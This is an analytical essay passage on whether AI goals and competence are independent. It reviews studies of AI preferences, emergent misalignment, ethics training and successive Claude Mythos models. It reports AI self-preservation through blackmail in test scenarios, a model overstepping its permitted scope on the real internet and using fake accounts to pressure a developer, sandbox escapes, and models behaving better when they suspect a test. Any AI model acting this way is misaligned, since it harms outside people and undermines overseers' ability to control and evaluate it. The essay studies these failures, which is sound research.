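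The models' preferences fit neither of the main theories of convergence well. Nick Land's view implies that more capable models would care more about power and intelligence. But the models' moderate liking for non-coercive power did not grow with capability, and more capable models were generally more averse to coercive power. That aversion might look like moral insight, but other preferences do not. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and its choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

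Larger models gave lower ratings than smaller ones did to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed, which fits the argument about Gandhi and the murder pill. This is weak evidence that more capable agents protect their goals, since the models were only rating descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues note that the result does not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

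### Why the two results are compatible

*Utility Engineering* measures whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. The model has to answer with a single letter, and the fitted utilities model variation between answers as noise around an average. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures whether a model's mistakes are consistent, using tasks that may require long reasoning or many actions, and variation between answers is part of what it measures.

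A model could therefore look coherent when measured by how consistent its preferences are, but incoherent when measured by how consistent its failures are. For example, it might always prefer the outcome with more paperclips, but when managing a factory, order too much wire in one run, forget to pay the electricity bill in another and sell the machines in a third.

The paperclip maximiser of the orthogonality thesis needs both consistent preferences and the ability to act consistently over long tasks. The experiments suggest that AI systems develop consistent preferences over simple choices fairly easily with scale, but develop the ability to act consistently over long tasks less easily. This ability is part of competence rather than part of a goal, because any agent would need it, whatever it wanted.

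### Plans and goals inside networks

If a network stored its goal separately from its planning machinery, researchers might be able to change the goal and watch the network plan for the new one. Experiments have come closest to this in small game-playing networks.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Its designers gave it no explicit world model or search routine. The researchers trained probes to read its internal activity and found that it represented the direction in which it would later move, or push a box, from particular squares. It formed and improved these plans before acting. The researchers could make it follow a different route by altering the plans inside the network.

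The experiment is good evidence that a learned policy can contain something like a planner, even if nobody built one in. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the researchers changed the network's plan but not its aim of getting boxes onto marked squares. The network can accept new goals in one narrow sense, since it makes a new plan when the marks are in different places. But the rule that boxes belong on marks is somewhere in its weights, and the experiment does not show that anyone could replace that rule and keep the planning.

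Training can also accidentally separate competence from the intended goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys. It learned to seek keys as well as opened chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then destroyed the forest where they were not. Such agents keep much of their skill in a new setting but use it for something their trainers did not want.

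Thorstad points out that many of these examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to a catastrophe. He expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer and milder. To illustrate this, he told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it doesn't show how the model would act when it had a task to finish.

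Researchers can find information about values inside language models, but they have not isolated a goal in the way the thesis describes. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's utility for an outcome from its internal activity. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose. The researchers also trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training. The training changed the model's values but did not identify a separate part that held them.

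Researchers are not close to a complete map of a large network, which might reveal a goal slot like that of a factored agent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand networks fully and towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The evidence from inside networks gives some support to the idea that planning and values leave separate traces, but very little to the idea that trained systems have such a goal slot.

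### Changing values while keeping skill

Researchers can train a network a little further and see which of its abilities and choices change. This lets them test whether they can change a goal in the network, even if they have not found where the goal is.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with code that has security flaws and does not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security.

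The flawed code was the same in both cases in the experiment, so learning to write it did not cause the bad behaviour. The cause seems to have been what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A small amount of training redirected much of the model's existing knowledge to different ends, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a mind that knows this much about morality must also be motivated by it.

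OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness improved its behaviour on a wide range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, using only 100 training steps with 512 answers in each. The model improved on subjects outside its training and became better at resisting prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker for two other models. They suggest that their training data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

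In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested more directly whether behaviour can improve while skill stays the same. They had AI agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce one of ten problems, such as deception or flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and largely preserved general capability. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and outperformed methods that 28 experienced human researchers devised in up to eight hours.

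The experiment shows that people, or AIs working for them, can often find a way to change either a system's values or its skills without doing much damage to the other. It does not show that the two usually change separately, because the agents were looking for methods that preserved capability.

Further training that changes a language model's values provides some of the best available evidence for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, at least at current levels of ability. This training adjusts the numbers in a network and normally adds few or none, so the network stays about the same size and does about the same amount of computation for each word. If the model is equally capable afterward but behaves according to different values, then neither set of values needed noticeably more machinery. The comparison is rough, because the number of parameters only sets an upper limit on description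 length, and the changes are mostly in how a model treats people. No one has trained a language model to care only about making paperclips and then checked that it was as good at physics as before.

### How widely a change in values spreads

If a single goal controlled everything a network did, changing that goal would change its behaviour everywhere, whereas training would have to change a large collection of habits one at a time. Experiments at Anthropic have found some results of each kind.

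In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which an AI can achieve its assigned goal, or avoid being switched off, by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it did such things. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

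| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens in which an AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with explicit ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of examples with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The examples of good advice were the least like the test, because in them a person faces the dilemma and the AI only helps to think it through, while in the test the AI has to act. Yet they worked as well as a set 28 times as large whose examples were closer to the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

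Training on situations like the test improved the model's score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the model seems to have learned only how to act in one kind of situation. Training on good advice did improve the results of an audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

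Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour arose because most of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, so in unfamiliar situations where it could act, the model fell back on what it had learned from text written by people, including stories about dangerous AIs. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The network and its skills were the same in both cases, but the values it acted on depended partly on the character it was playing.

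These results partly support critics who think that values and understanding are linked, because explaining why an action was wrong changed the model's behaviour far more than showing it the right action. But Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases, could already explain the reasons, since it wrote the good advice itself. Its knowledge of ethics was not enough without training that connected that knowledge to its choices, which fits Dung's example of the amoral philosophy professor.

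By December 2026, Anthropic's experience was less encouraging than the best of these experiments. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement about many training efforts rather than the result of one experiment, but the people making it can examine the models closely.

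The effects of Betley's narrow training spread widely, which a set of unconnected habits cannot explain. The effects of much of Anthropic's training did not, and a single separate goal cannot easily explain that. Current models probably have some dispositions that affect many situations and many others that are tied to particular ones. This supports Taylor's doubts about whether real agents divide neatly into a goal and everything else. It does not support her further claim that greater intelligence changes an agent's goals, because the researchers changed the models' behaviour through training, not by making them more intelligent.

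### Misbehaviour in successive models

Comparing models as they improve is another way to look for a connection between competence and goals. Anthropic released several versions of its most capable model, Claude Mythos, in 2026. It also offers each version to the public as Fable, with stricter safeguards against misuse.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer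 to approve harmful code.

The model resembled a paperclip maximiser in that it used considerable skill to reach a worthless target and ignored the people in the way. But when Anthropic assessed other cybersecurity incidents, it found that its models' misaligned actions were all part of trying to solve the exercises they had been set. The behaviour therefore looks like excessive persistence with an assigned task, which need not have been a terminal goal. The incidents are still evidence against the hope that a model this capable would work out for itself which methods were unacceptable and avoid them.

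The system card for Mythos 5, the report that Anthropic publishes with a model, described its behaviour in ordinary tests as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. After the incidents came to light, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low".

In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on an experiment with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, both later models.

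Mythos 5.2 improved without becoming less capable. Mythos 5.1 had already matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity skill. The independent evaluator METR (2026) then judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was also better at finding security flaws, a skill that would help a model escape. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the model wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

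Misbehaviour in the sandbox therefore fell by a factor of more than 12 while competence rose. This is evidence against the view that capable systems inevitably break rules to get what they want. It is poor evidence that competence makes systems behave well, because Anthropic was also changing how it trained its models and trying to reduce such behaviour. Taken with the record of Mythos 5, the figures fit the orthogonality thesis best. Among these models, behaviour seems to depend more on the details of training than on skill. But a few models from one company cannot establish a general rule, and each version differs from the last in many ways.

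### Models that suspect a test

The fall from 39% to 3.1% may also overstate the improvement, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

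Mythos 5.2 seems to be more aware of tests than its predecessors. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses audits in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity. The audits looked for cases where a model privately treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. An AI judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

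As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the models' behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that its actions have no real consequences. During one cybersecurity incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

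For suspicion of being tested to explain the whole drop in the average from 39% to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios. This assumes that it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and otherwise leaves the sandbox as often as Mythos 5 did. 92% is much higher than 43%, but the 43% comes from different situations and counts only cases where suspicion affected a choice, so it does not rule this explanation out.

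Researchers could learn more by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and repeating the sandbox test. If Mythos 5.2 still left the sandbox about 3% of the time, the new training would probably explain the low rate. If the rate rose towards 39%, the model would mainly have become better at recognising when to behave, which is a gain in competence without much improvement in its goals.
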